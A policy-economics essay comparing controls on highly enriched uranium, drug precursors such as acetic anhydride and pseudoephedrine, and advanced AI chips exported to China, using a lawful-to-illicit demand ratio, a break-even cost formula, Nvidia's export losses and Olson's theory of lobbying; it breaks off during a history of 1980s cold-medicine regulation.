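# How the Size of Lawful Civilian Demand Affects Controls on Fissile Material, Chemicals and AI Chips

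## Supply controls and the ratio of lawful to illicit demand

A supply control is a rule that limits who may make, buy, export or hold a physical input to a dangerous activity. Governments apply such rules to enriched uranium, which can fuel reactors or bombs, and to acetic anhydride, a liquid used to make aspirin and to turn morphine into heroin. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the processors that train large AI models. Nearly all of these goods have lawful buyers as well as illicit ones, and the lawful market may be tiny or enormous. Regulators have to decide how much lawful trade to burden in order to stop a given amount of illicit trade.

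Governments also ban finished weapons and punish harmful conduct, but those rules take effect late. A finished bomb or a kilogram of heroin is easy to hide, and some harms are too large for anyone to compensate. For this reason, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) suggests reserving controls on computing hardware for catastrophic and national-security risks. Controlling inputs also helps because secret activities have to obtain them from ordinary businesses. A trafficker can hide a laboratory but not a chemical industry, and so buys from the lawful one. This is the main argument for controlling chemicals in the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's annual survey, the *World Drug Report 2014*, and it has grown stronger with synthetic drugs, which leave the police no crop to destroy.

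Knowledge is harder to control than physical inputs. Sastry and colleagues point out that information about bomb design has often not been enough to produce a bomb, because the builder still needs the material. In AI, people can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, while a chip can be in only one place at a time and a seller can withhold it. But controls on inputs are imprecise, because uranium, acetic anhydride and chips also have beneficial uses, and a harmful shipment can look the same as a legitimate one at the moment of sale.

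### Three controlled goods

Fissile material can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. The main kinds are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235. Power companies buy uranium enriched to only a few per cent. HEU has far fewer civilian customers, mostly research reactors and makers of medical isotopes. The controls are meant to keep fissile material from terrorist groups and from states seeking their first nuclear weapon. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track civilian material using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which they cannot rule out a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. Exporting states coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

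A precursor is a chemical from which someone can make a drug, an explosive or a chemical weapon. The standard example for heroin is acetic anhydride, which heroin makers use in a single reaction with morphine. Manufacturers also use it to make aspirin, photographic film, spectacle frames, synthetic fibres, dyes and brake fluid. The international rules on drug precursors come from a 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking, which covered 23 chemicals by January 2014. For the more tightly controlled ones, including acetic anhydride, an importing country can insist on notice before a shipment leaves. The rules are meant to stop sales to anyone who intends to make illicit drugs, whatever their nationality.

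An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to train and run AI models. The data-center GPUs made by the American company Nvidia are one example. The main lawful customers are cloud companies and AI developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods with military uses and decides which chips need a licence for which destinations. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of all chips above certain performance levels, and a year later it widened the rule. Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

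### The demand ratio

Lawful demand is the quantity that buyers want for uses the control permits. Illicit demand is the quantity that forbidden buyers want, or that anyone wants for a forbidden use. The demand ratio, R, is lawful demand divided by illicit demand, both measured in the same unit over the same period. Illicit demand is therefore 1/(1 + R) of the total, so at a ratio of 30, one of every 31 units demanded is illicit.

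Diversion is the movement of a lawfully made or sold good to a forbidden buyer or use. If the ratio of lawful to illicit demand is R, diverting 1/R of the lawful flow would satisfy every forbidden buyer. At a ratio of 3,000, that share is about 0.03%, so even if officials prevented diversion of 99.9% of the trade, the remaining 0.1% would be three times what traffickers want. At a ratio of 30, the same 0.1% would meet only 3% of illicit demand. This is the simplest reason to expect a high ratio to make a control hard to enforce.

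A market's size in dollars does not indicate its ratio of lawful to illicit demand. Lawful demand for acetic anhydride exceeds illicit demand thousands of times over, yet world trade in it was only about $0.4 billion in 2012, according to UNODC. The chip market is much larger, but its ratio is lower. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, the largest case in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China by the research group Epoch AI. If the charge is right, that one scheme moved goods worth about six times the 2012 world trade in acetic anhydride.

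The ratio of lawful to illicit demand does not measure the number of lawful buyers, and is the same whether ten firms or ten thousand make up the lawful side. Between 2007 and 2012, 118 governments reported imports of acetic anhydride. *EU Drug Market*, an analysis by the European Union Drugs Agency, reports that about 80% of the almost 1.1 billion litres traded internationally in the year to November 2022 went to a small number of chemical companies in Europe. An inspector could get to know those companies more easily than the remaining small purchasers.

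The ratio also doesn't show how many dangerous quantities the lawful flow contains. Suppose a civilian programme uses 1,000 kg of uranium-235 in HEU each year, which is 40 significant quantities. If forbidden buyers want enough for two bombs in total, or 50 kg, the ratio is 20 to 1. If they want enough for twenty bombs, it falls to 2 to 1. The flow contains 40 significant quantities in both cases, and losing even one would be a disaster. Heroin has no such threshold, since the harm grows roughly with the tonnage. The stakes can therefore be very high even when the ratio is modest, and for fissile material the number of significant quantities is probably more useful than the ratio.

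### Who counts as a forbidden buyer

The size of illicit demand depends on which purchases the law prohibits, and American chip policy shows how much that can change. In 2019 the United States put restrictions on named firms, notably the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. In 2022 it restricted advanced chips for China in general.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that buyers outside China want 20 million H100-equivalents and buyers inside China want 2 million, of which military users want 100,000. A ban on Chinese military users leaves 21.9 million units of lawful demand and 100,000 of illicit demand, a ratio of 219 to 1. A ban on all Chinese buyers leaves 20 million lawful and 2 million illicit, a ratio of 10 to 1, even though the chips and the demand for them are the same in both cases.

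Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier rules, and Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for it. Purchases that had been lawful then became smuggling unless the seller had a licence. The United States lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers are generally allowed to rent the same computing power from data centers abroad, so renting adds to lawful demand while importing the hardware adds to illicit demand. It also notes that reselling a smuggled chip inside China breaks no Chinese law.

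Chemical controls can depend on a shipment's destination as well as its purpose. In November 2025 China added 13 precursors of fentanyl-type drugs to its export control list, with measures that apply only to exports to the United States, Mexico and Canada, and it added three more in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China warns against diversion of two chemicals for narcotics production* (2026).

### Two worked ratios

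Around 2014 Yury Fedotov, the head of UNODC, wrote in *Let's work together to stop heroin being produced* that world output of acetic anhydride was about 2 million tonnes a year and that heroin makers needed about 640 tonnes. That is a ratio of roughly 3,000 to 1. The output figure is uncertain. UNODC's own report of that year cites estimates from 1.1 to 2.3 million tonnes, which would put the ratio between 1,700 and 3,600 to 1.

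In a newer comparison, the EU agency estimates that turning Afghanistan's 2022 opium harvest into heroin would have taken between 240,000 and 725,000 litres of acetic anhydride. Lawful imports were 1.1 billion litres, or about 1,500 to 4,600 times as much. The comparison is inexact because Afghanistan grew only about 80% of the world's illicit opium that year, and the import figure excludes acetic anhydride used in the country where it was made.

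Heroin production has since fallen. After the Taliban banned poppy growing, Afghan opium output dropped from 6,200 tonnes in 2022 to 333 tonnes in 2023. World heroin output in 2024 was 193 to 211 tonnes, according to *WDR25 Special points of interest* (2025), a digest of UNODC's 2025 drug report. AsiaOne's *Global trade in cocaine, methamphetamine is booming, UN drug report shows* (2026) reports that new drugs are filling the gap left by the collapse in heroin supply. EUDA's figures imply that each kilogram of heroin takes 1 to 2.5 litres of acetic anhydride, so the 2024 output needed about 190,000 to 530,000 litres. If lawful imports stayed at their 2022 level, the ratio of lawful to illicit demand is now between 2,100 and 5,700 to one. A ban on poppies can therefore raise the ratio without any change in the lawful chemical trade. Three thousand to one remains a fair order of magnitude,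 though some acetic anhydride is used for other drugs, including to make an intermediate for methamphetamine.

Epoch AI estimates, from indictments and press investigations, that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That was roughly 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power, which implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents and a ratio of lawful to smuggled computing power of roughly 30 to 1. The estimate's 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so the ratio could be as high as about 75 to 1 or as low as 13 to 1. The chip figures are accumulated stocks, whereas the chemical figures are yearly flows, but each ratio compares like with like.

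Local ratios can differ greatly from the worldwide one. Cocaine makers need potassium permanganate, a common disinfectant and water-treatment chemical, and UNODC put their needs at 385 tonnes a year. World exports in 2012 were 25,400 tonnes, 66 times as much, but lawful imports into Latin America and the Caribbean, where the cocaine makers are, averaged only 1,500 tonnes. Afghanistan had no lawful trade in acetic anhydride, so its local ratio was zero and any of the chemical found there was suspect.

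| Good and market | Lawful quantity | Illicit quantity | Ratio | Source of quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetic anhydride, world output, about 2014 | 2 million tonnes a year | 640 tonnes a year | about 3,000 to 1 | Fedotov |
| Acetic anhydride, world imports, 2021–22 | 1.1 billion litres | 240,000–725,000 litres (Afghan heroin) | 1,500–4,600 to 1 | EUDA |
| Potassium permanganate, imports to Latin America and the Caribbean, 2007–12 | 1,500 tonnes a year | 385 tonnes a year | about 4 to 1 | UNODC |
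| AI chips, world stock, end of 2025 | about 21 million H100-equivalents | 660,000 | about 30 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| AI chips, stock in China, end of 2025 | about 1.2 million H100-equivalents | 660,000 | about 2 to 1 | Epoch AI |

All the illicit quantities in the table are estimates of what forbidden buyers obtained or used, which is less than they wanted. Police and customs seized about 130 tonnes of acetic anhydride a year between 2007 and 2012. If all of it was going to heroin laboratories, traffickers were trying to get about 770 tonnes a year, and the older ratio drops to about 2,600. The gap is probably much larger for chips. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's central estimate. That estimate also excludes Chinese firms that wanted banned chips but settled for domestic ones or could not afford resellers' prices, which may be one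 and a half to two times the manufacturer's.

Observed diversion is a lower bound on illicit demand, so a ratio of lawful to illicit demand that uses it will tend to be too high. The bias is largest for the most effective controls. Known thefts of fissile material are so rare that a ratio computed from them would be huge, even though the lawful market for highly enriched uranium is small and some governments badly want nuclear weapons. Some lawful demand also goes unmet. For example, state-of-the-art chips were in short supply when Belfield (2024) wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

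The AI chip market, though vast, has a ratio about a hundred times lower than the market for a little-known industrial liquid, and the true ratio for chips is probably lower still. Few people who follow chip smuggling would say that chips are easy to control, though they should be much easier to control than the liquid if only the ratio mattered. Either the ratio matters less than it seems to, or something else about chips, perhaps their price or the wealth of the excluded buyers, outweighs it.

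### Chips compared with uranium

Several writers have proposed fissile material as the model for controlling chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes furthest, urging governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Its argument rests mostly on physical similarities. Chips and enriched uranium are both difficult and expensive to make. The paper also argues that the amount of computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield, and cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests. Inspectors can also find and count chips. The paper proposes licences that record every recipient and resale, more end-use checks (official visits to confirm that the stated buyer has an exported good and is using it as stated),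 and chips that can report their own location.

Hendrycks and colleagues define forbidden buyers somewhat differently from American law. They worry most about "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and hope that China will come to guard its own chips as Russia guards its uranium. If only rogue actors were barred, illicit demand would be a small fraction of what it is under a ban on Chinese buyers, and the demand ratio would be far higher. But they also cite the rerouting of chips from Singapore to China as an example of the smuggling they want to stop. The analogy with uranium thus covers two policies that would have very different ratios.

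Sastry and colleagues had compared AI with nuclear technology a year earlier, and more cautiously. They note that mining and enrichment turn ore into reactor fuel or bomb material, much as chip production and training turn raw materials into AI models that may be safe or harmful. Both processes are slow and expensive, and officials could monitor each stage. They also list differences. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing, and it gives off no radiation that port detectors could pick up. Once a developer publishes a trained model, others can run it without the hardware used to train it, which has no obvious parallel in nuclear weapons. A footnote adds that enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable AI model, which is the closest their discussion of the analogy comes to considering the size of lawful demand.

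Belfield counts only one to three companies worldwide at many steps in the AI chip supply chain, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. On that measure chips look easier to control than nuclear goods, and he has described the American chip rules as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, quotes that description but adds that the rules rest on the assumption that officials can verify where a chip is after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. The objection seems right, because having few sellers helps a government stop a sale at the source but doesn't help it stop a lawful customer from reselling the goods.

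### The claim at issue

People who work on precursors tend to see a large lawful market as an obstacle to control. The EU agency attributes the difficulty of stopping diversion to the wide range of lawful uses for acetic anhydride and the small amounts needed to make heroin. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties, takes the same view of chemicals and equipment in general. It wrote in its precursors report for 2024 that makers of illicit drugs divert only a small portion of the goods on offer, which makes controls hard to develop and implement. The broad claim is that a large lawful market makes a control more expensive, less popular and harder to enforce. If that is true, such controls should also be less durable, meaning less likely to stay in force and keep limiting forbidden access for many years.

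A control can meet one part of that definition without meeting the other. Acetic anhydride has remained under international control since the 1988 convention, while its lawful uses have grown considerably. It is less clear how much this control limits traffickers, since they can switch to chemicals that no treaty lists. Of the 147 chemicals in recent incident reports to INCB, fewer than 15% were under international control. The American chip controls, where the ratio of lawful to illicit demand is perhaps a hundredth of that for acetic anhydride, went through major changes in 2022, in 2023 and twice in 2025.

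## How the cost of a control grows with lawful trade

Some costs of a control grow with lawful trade. Others depend on how many buyers the law excludes or on the sellers' finances, and would not fall if the lawful market halved.

### Four kinds of cost

Every lawful sale that needs a licence brings paperwork and delay. If lawful trade doubles, both roughly double, although the number of transactions matters more than the quantity of goods, since one licence may cover ten chips or ten thousand. The official estimates for chips are very small. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licences to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and began to judge applications case by case. In the Federal Register (2026) it estimated that each application takes 29.7 minutes and that exporters would file 100 more a year. It put the extra work at 28.3 hours, though 100 applications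 at that rate would take nearly 50.

Filling in the form takes half an hour, but the exporter must also have an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment, list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely, and show that the buyer screens its own users. Delay can cost even more. If a $50,000 chip waits a month for a licence and capital costs 10% a year, the wait costs about $400, not counting the value of the work the chip would have done.

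Officials and cautious sellers will also refuse some lawful sales by mistake, and at a constant error rate these refusals grow with lawful trade. If they refuse one lawful unit in a thousand, a demand ratio of 3,000 to 1 means three lawful units are refused for every unit that illicit buyers want. At a ratio of 30 to 1, the figure is 0.03 lawful units.

Regulators can reduce both costs by exempting buyers they consider low-risk. A November BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. A control may therefore burden much less than the whole lawful market.

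Sales that the law forbids outright are another matter. They are illicit demand by definition, so their cost grows with the size of the excluded group. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that favours tight controls, puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 restrictions at 26%. If demand in the rest of the world doubled, a ban on Chinese buyers would cost Nvidia the same sales as before, and they would be a smaller part of its business. To that extent a large lawful market makes a ban easier for sellers to bear, which is the opposite of the broad claim. (The excluded buyers lose too, but American officials presumably don't count that, since depriving them is the purpose.)

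The last cost is the research that the lost revenue would have funded. It depends on how much profit the seller loses and what it would have done with the money. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, including research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. An extra billion from China would probably have gone to shareholders too. A ban could still discourage research by a company with plenty of cash, because designing a chip costs the same however many countries buy it, and a smaller market lowers the return on that design. But this effect seems unlikely to matter much for a company whose revenue has just doubled in a year.

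Smaller suppliers may have less room to absorb the cost of controls. But the makers of chip-manufacturing equipment initially warned of a "death spiral" and then did very well in the first two years of controls, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*.

### The break-even ratio

The costs that grow with lawful trade set a limit on the ratio at which a control is worth having. Suppose the control costs *c* for each lawful unit, blocks a share *b* of illicit units, and prevents harm worth *h* for each unit blocked. With *L* lawful units and *I* illicit units, the total cost is *cL* and the total benefit is *bhI*. The control pays if

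*cL* < *bhI*.

Dividing both sides by *cI* leaves the demand ratio, *R* = *L*/*I*, on the left:

*R* < *b* × *h* / *c*.

If *c* = $1, *b* = 0.2 and *h* = $500, the limit is 0.2 × 500 / 1, or 100 lawful units to 1 illicit unit. If illicit buyers want 1,000 units, the control blocks 200 of them and prevents $100,000 of harm. At a ratio of 50 to 1, there are 50,000 lawful units and the control costs $50,000, half the value of the harm it prevents. At 200 to 1, it costs $200,000, twice the value of the harm it prevents, though it still blocks 200 illicit units.

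A stricter control usually raises both *b* and *c*, so it can pass the test and still be worse than a lighter one. Suppose officials tighten this control so that it blocks 30% of illicit units at a cost of $3 per lawful unit. The limit falls to 50 to 1. At an actual ratio of 40 to 1, the stricter version prevents $150 of harm for each illicit unit demanded and costs $120, a gain of $30. The lighter version prevents $100 of harm and costs $40, a gain of $60. Tightening is worthwhile only if the ratio is below the extra share blocked times *h*, divided by the extra cost per lawful unit. Here that is 0.1 × 500 / 2, or 25 to 1. As the lawful market grows relative to illicit demand, the lighter control therefore becomes the better choice well before removing the control does.

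The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as an agency's staff and databases. These grow little with lawful trade, but they are large relative to the harm prevented when the illicit market is small. The formula also treats *b* as independent of the ratio, which overstates the control's effectiveness if illicit sales are harder to find among many lawful ones. *b* should count only the units that forbidden buyers fail to replace elsewhere.

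### How much harm a blocked unit prevents

For bomb material, *h* is so large that the limit hardly matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear explosion in a city would do $1 trillion of damage, and that a group with 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU has a one in a hundred chance of building and using a bomb. Keeping 25 kg from such a group then prevents $10 billion of expected harm, or $400 million per kilogram. With *b* still at 0.2, a control that cost $10,000 per lawful kilogram would be worthwhile at any ratio below 8,000 to 1. At $1 per kilogram, the limit would be 80 million to 1. Governments can therefore justify guards, inspections and detailed accounts for HEU that would ruin the trade in an industrial chemical, and could do so even if the lawful HEU market were far larger.

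Acetic anhydride shows that a high ratio can also be tolerable when *c* is very small. A control that cost traders one cent a litre would have cost about $11 million on the 1.1 billion litres traded internationally in 2021–22. At a ratio of 3,000 to 1 and with *b* at 0.2, the control would be worth its cost if each blocked litre prevented more than $150 of harm. A litre is enough for roughly 0.4 to 1 kg of heroin, so that threshold is low, provided that the trafficker makes less heroin as a result. At a dollar a litre, the threshold would rise to $15,000, and the case for the control would be much less obvious.

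For AI chips, with a ratio of 30 to 1 and *b* still at 0.2, *h* must be more than 150 times *c*. If the control imposed the $400 delay described above on every lawful chip, each blocked chip would have to prevent more than $60,000 of harm, which is more than the chip's price. If it delayed only one lawful chip in twenty, the average cost per lawful chip would be $20 and the threshold would fall to $3,000.

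| Control (all figures illustrative, *b* = 0.2) | Cost per lawful unit, *c* | Harm prevented per blocked unit, *h* | Ratio below which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | $1 | $500 | 100 to 1 |
| Acetic anhydride, per litre | $0.01 | $1,000 | 20,000 to 1 |
| HEU, per kg of uranium-235 | $10,000 | $400 million | 8,000 to 1 |
| AI chips, light burden, low harm | $20 | $3,000 | 30 to 1 |
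| AI chips, heavy burden, low harm | $400 | $3,000 | 1.5 to 1 |
| AI chips, light burden, high harm | $20 | $100,000 | 1,000 to 1 |

Nobody knows which of the chip rows is most accurate, mainly because *h* is uncertain. A litre of acetic anhydride makes a fairly predictable amount of heroin, but a chip might be used to recommend videos or to help train a model that finds weaknesses in another country's power grid, and no single chip contributes much to either. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group often sceptical of regulation, argues that the value of the controls depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, denying China chips until then could matter a great deal. If it takes a decade or more, China may have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls would have cost American companies revenue while hastening Chinese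 independence. In that case *h* could be negative.

IFP measures the American lead in computing power rather than the dollar value of the harm. It forecast that in 2026 American chip companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. It also forecast that buyers in the United States would get three quarters of the American chips that did not go to China. With a complete ban and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China. If smugglers took 4% of American output, or about 276,000 B300-equivalents, that ratio would fall to between 11 and 12.

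A small leak makes such a difference in this calculation because China would get more chips from smuggling than it is forecast to make. So *h* is highest for the first chips smuggled in and falls as Chinese companies make more of their own. The 4% is a rough figure, because IFP assumed that smuggling would take the same share of output in 2026 as in 2024. A lead in computing power is also only a proxy for harm. A very costly control is worth accepting for someone who thinks that a 31-fold lead would prevent a war and an 11-fold lead would not, but not for someone who thinks both leads are ample.

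In practice the inequality is more useful rearranged as *h* > *cR*/*b*, which shows how much harm blocking each unit must prevent for a given control to be worthwhile. Officials may not be able to estimate the harm from a smuggled chip, but they can perhaps say whether they believe it is more than $3,000.

### Cold medicine in Indiana

The best measurements of what a control costs lawful buyers come from pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant that is also a precursor of methamphetamine. In 2015 Indiana's legislature considered a bill to require a prescription for it, and three researchers at Ball State University estimated what that would cost. One of them, Michael Hicks, summarised the results in the Center for Business and Economic Research's *No End to the Meth Scourge* (2015).

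Households would pay most, between $16 million and $61 million a year, for trips to the doctor and the pharmacy, fees and dearer medicines. Employers would lose between just under $10 million and more than $27 million because staff would miss work for appointments. The state would spend about $1.8 million more on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and would lose up to $1.3 million in sales tax. Inside INdiana Business gives $900,000 as the low end of the tax loss. (In Ball State Daily News' *Making common meth precursor prescription-only would cost Indiana millions, study says* (2015), the Medicaid figure is $5.8 million, but the difference is small beside the household costs.)

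Hicks gives the total as more than $90 million a year, the sum of the high estimates. The low estimates add up to about $29 million. Indiana had around 6.6 million people, so the cost would have been between $4 and $14 per resident. Only about $3 million of it would have appeared in the state's budget. The rest consisted of small inconveniences to a very large number of people with colds, which a legislature looking at public spending alone would have missed.

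The researchers measured costs, and the total does not settle whether the law was a good idea. Hicks thought it was not, because he found no sign that similar laws in Oregon and Mississippi had reduced methamphetamine use. If he is right, *b* × *h* is zero and no ratio is low enough to justify the law. He also cites a US Drug Enforcement Administration estimate that 90% of the drug came from Mexico. If so, a rule on Indiana's pharmacies could block little of the supply. The law would have covered even the highest estimate of its costs if it had prevented $100 million of harm a year.

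Doctors' fees and lost wages are also only part of *c*. Finlay (2015) describes the first study to measure how much buyers of cold medicine mind the restrictions themselves, including showing identification, limits on quantity and needing a prescription. An industry-backed study, reported in The Tan Sheet's *Prescription PSE Law Would Cripple Sales, Push Costs*, projected that a nationwide prescription rule would cut pseudoephedrine use by 83% and leave some 60 million people with untreated colds or allergies. The manufacturers had an interest in a high estimate, but such rules do drive away many lawful buyers, and this can distort the demand ratio. If the ratio starts at 100 to 1 and the control drives away 83% of lawful purchases, the ratio measured afterwards is 17 to 1. The control then seems to cost less than it does, because the people it hurt most have left the market.

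### Nvidia's losses on the H20

Chip controls have caused one large, well-documented loss. When the US began requiring a licence to export the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had large stocks of the chip and contracts to make more. It took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. It also said that it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. The lost sales equal about 12% of Nvidia's $90.8 billion revenue over those six months. Adding the charge to the lost sales would double-count some of the loss, because some of the stock that Nvidia wrote off would have earned part of the missing revenue.

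These losses came from the size of the excluded market and the suddenness of the change, not from the size of the lawful market. If the government had given a year's notice, Nvidia could have sold off its stock and used the manufacturing capacity for other chips. Even without notice, it recovered a little of the loss by selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the following quarter.

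The losses of other American suppliers are harder to add up. The International Center for Law & Economics describes the effect on companies such as Nvidia as mixed, since the controls close off a market but may also hold back Chinese competitors. Counting forbidden sales would also overstate the loss if the same factories could supply other buyers.

### When every refused chip has another buyer

The ban on Chinese buyers seems to be costing Nvidia little at present. Its data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. The company expects total revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-center computing products to China, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

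Nvidia's fast growth does not by itself show how much it lost by being shut out of China. That depends on whether it could have made chips for China in addition to those it sold elsewhere, and its own statements indicate that it could not. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that supply would remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026) reports that Nvidia also warned of shortages of memory components. Demand has not slackened since, and by November the company had raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

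IFP explains that less powerful chips for China need the same memory, advanced wafers and packaging lines as the best chips for American customers. In a shortage, when the supply of these inputs is fixed, each chip made for one buyer means one fewer for another. Suppose the industry can make only eight chips. If none go to China, IFP's assumed split gives American buyers six and buyers in allied countries two. If China buys four, the Americans get three and the allies get one.

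A seller's loss from refusing a sale depends on whether another customer would buy the chip, and at what price. At a gross margin of about 75%, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to make. When factories have spare capacity, Nvidia loses about $30,000 by refusing a Chinese order for one. In a shortage, another customer buys the chip and Nvidia loses only the difference in price, which is $2,000 if that customer pays $38,000. Chinese buyers pay smugglers well above the manufacturer's price, so Nvidia might be able to charge them more than it charges others, but much of the smugglers' premium exists only because of the ban.

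A shortage helps lawful buyers caught up in the controls less than it helps sellers. If a data-center company in Malaysia waits three months for a licence, Nvidia can sell the chips to someone in Texas, but the Malaysian company still loses three months. The same is true when a licence is wrongly refused. Because a shortage reduces the seller's share of *c* but not the buyer's, suppliers' accounts are a poor guide to what the controls cost everyone else.

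BIS accounts for the shortage in its rules. Under the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register, a company that wants to sell H200-class chips to China must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Its shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. If companies certify honestly, they can still make only the sales for which no American buyer is waiting. Nvidia would lose the most by forgoing those sales, so leaving them possible avoids some of the most expensive refusals.

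But the shortage is partly a result of earlier decisions. Chip companies reserve factory capacity years ahead, and Kress told investors in November that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Nvidia would presumably have reserved more if it had expected to sell freely in China. The ban costs the company almost nothing over a single quarter, because supply is nearly fixed, but over five years supply can expand, and sales to other buyers don't replace all the lost Chinese sales.

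If supply caught up with demand, the cost could be large. If Chinese customers wanted a quantity equal to 26% of Nvidia's current data-center sales, in line with their old share of its revenue, and Nvidia could make all of it without selling less to others, the ban would cost about $28 billion in sales and $21 billion in gross profit every quarter. These figures are probably too high, because China has been restricting imports of some Nvidia chips to help its own manufacturers. IFP adds that Chinese companies with their own chips would rent less computing power from American cloud providers, whose losses would offset part of Nvidia's gain. The November 2026 rule makes this offset smaller, because data centers abroad now need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

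Even a loss of $21 billion a quarter would not force Nvidia to cut research, given its operating profit of $77.5 billion. The same loss would hurt a weaker competitor more, and would hurt Nvidia more if a glut drove prices down.

Spare capacity would also lower the break-even ratio. Each wrongful refusal would cost the seller its full margin, which raises *c*, and a smuggled chip would no longer leave an American buyer without one, which lowers *h*. In IFP's forecasts, if China bought 26% of Nvidia's planned output, the American lead would be 3.3 times with fixed supply and 4.0 times if factories could make up the difference. At the 4% that IFP assumes for smuggling, the lead would be 11.2 times and 11.7 times respectively, so most of the change in the ratio would come through *c*. None of this is likely before 2028, on Kress's forecast.

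## Who supports a control and who opposes it

A control can fail even when its benefits far exceed its costs, because the people who pay for it are rarely the people it protects. The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why those who pay often get the policy they want.

### Olson's argument

A change in the law benefits everyone on the winning side, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each of them would rather leave the work to others. Olson argued that this temptation is weak in a small group whose members each have a lot at stake, and strong in a large group whose members each have a little. A firm will pay for a whole campaign by itself if

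*p* × *v* > *k*,

where *p* is how much the campaign raises the firm's chance of success, *v* is what the firm would lose under the control, and *k* is the cost of the campaign.

Suppose a control would prevent $330 million of harm a year, or $1 for each of 330 million Americans, and would cost each of five sellers $40 million a year. A $5 million campaign against the control would make it 20 percentage points less likely to pass. That reduction is worth $8 million to each seller (0.2 × $40 million), so any one of them would pay for the campaign alone. A citizen who paid for an equally effective campaign in favour would spend $5 million to gain 20 cents. The control will probably fail, even though its benefits exceed its costs by $130 million a year.

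If lawful sales double and the cost per unit stays the same, each seller's stake doubles while the harm to the public does not change. That is the simplest way a large lawful market creates opposition. But *v* also depends on how many firms share the market. If 500 firms share the same $200 million loss, each stands to lose $400,000 and the campaign is worth $80,000 to each. None will pay for it alone, so they need a trade association. Olson thought such associations survive by selling members something else, such as technical advice, and lobby on the side.

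Controls on a product with a large market can draw opposition from employees in many legislators' districts, customers who would suffer from a shortage, and the governments of foreign buyers. A product with a niche market usually has none of these defenders. Hardly anyone with money wanted to defend methaqualone, a sedative sold as Quaalude, and doctors had other sedatives to prescribe. In the early 1980s Gene Haislip, who ran the US Drug Enforcement Administration's work against diversion, set out to stop the trade in the drug and persuaded the few governments whose factories made the powder to restrict it. The only American manufacturer dropped the product in 1983, and Congress banned it the next year.

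Some small markets have determined defenders. Makers of medical isotopes used small amounts of HEU, and a 1992 American law let them import it only if they agreed to switch to less dangerous uranium when they could. In 2005, isotope producers and medical groups persuaded Congress to relax that condition for Canada and four European countries. Olson expected a handful of companies with a great deal at stake to succeed in this way, however few kilograms they buy. About seven years later, Congress set an end date for the exports.

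### Cold medicines in the 1980s

Haislip tried to repeat his earlier success by targeting methamphetamine, which illicit laboratories were making from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. In 1986 the DEA proposed that anyone selling these chemicals, as loose powder or finished tablets, should keep records and report suspicious orders. This time the lawful products were ordinary cold remedies, found in most American medicine cabinets. The Proprietary Association, which represented makers of non-prescription drugs, objected to rules that would cover them. Steve Suo reported in *The Oregonian* in 2004 that the association's lobbyist, Allan Rexinger, bypassed the DEA and went to the White House. The administration then sent Congress a bill that exempted any drug product a company could lawfully market.

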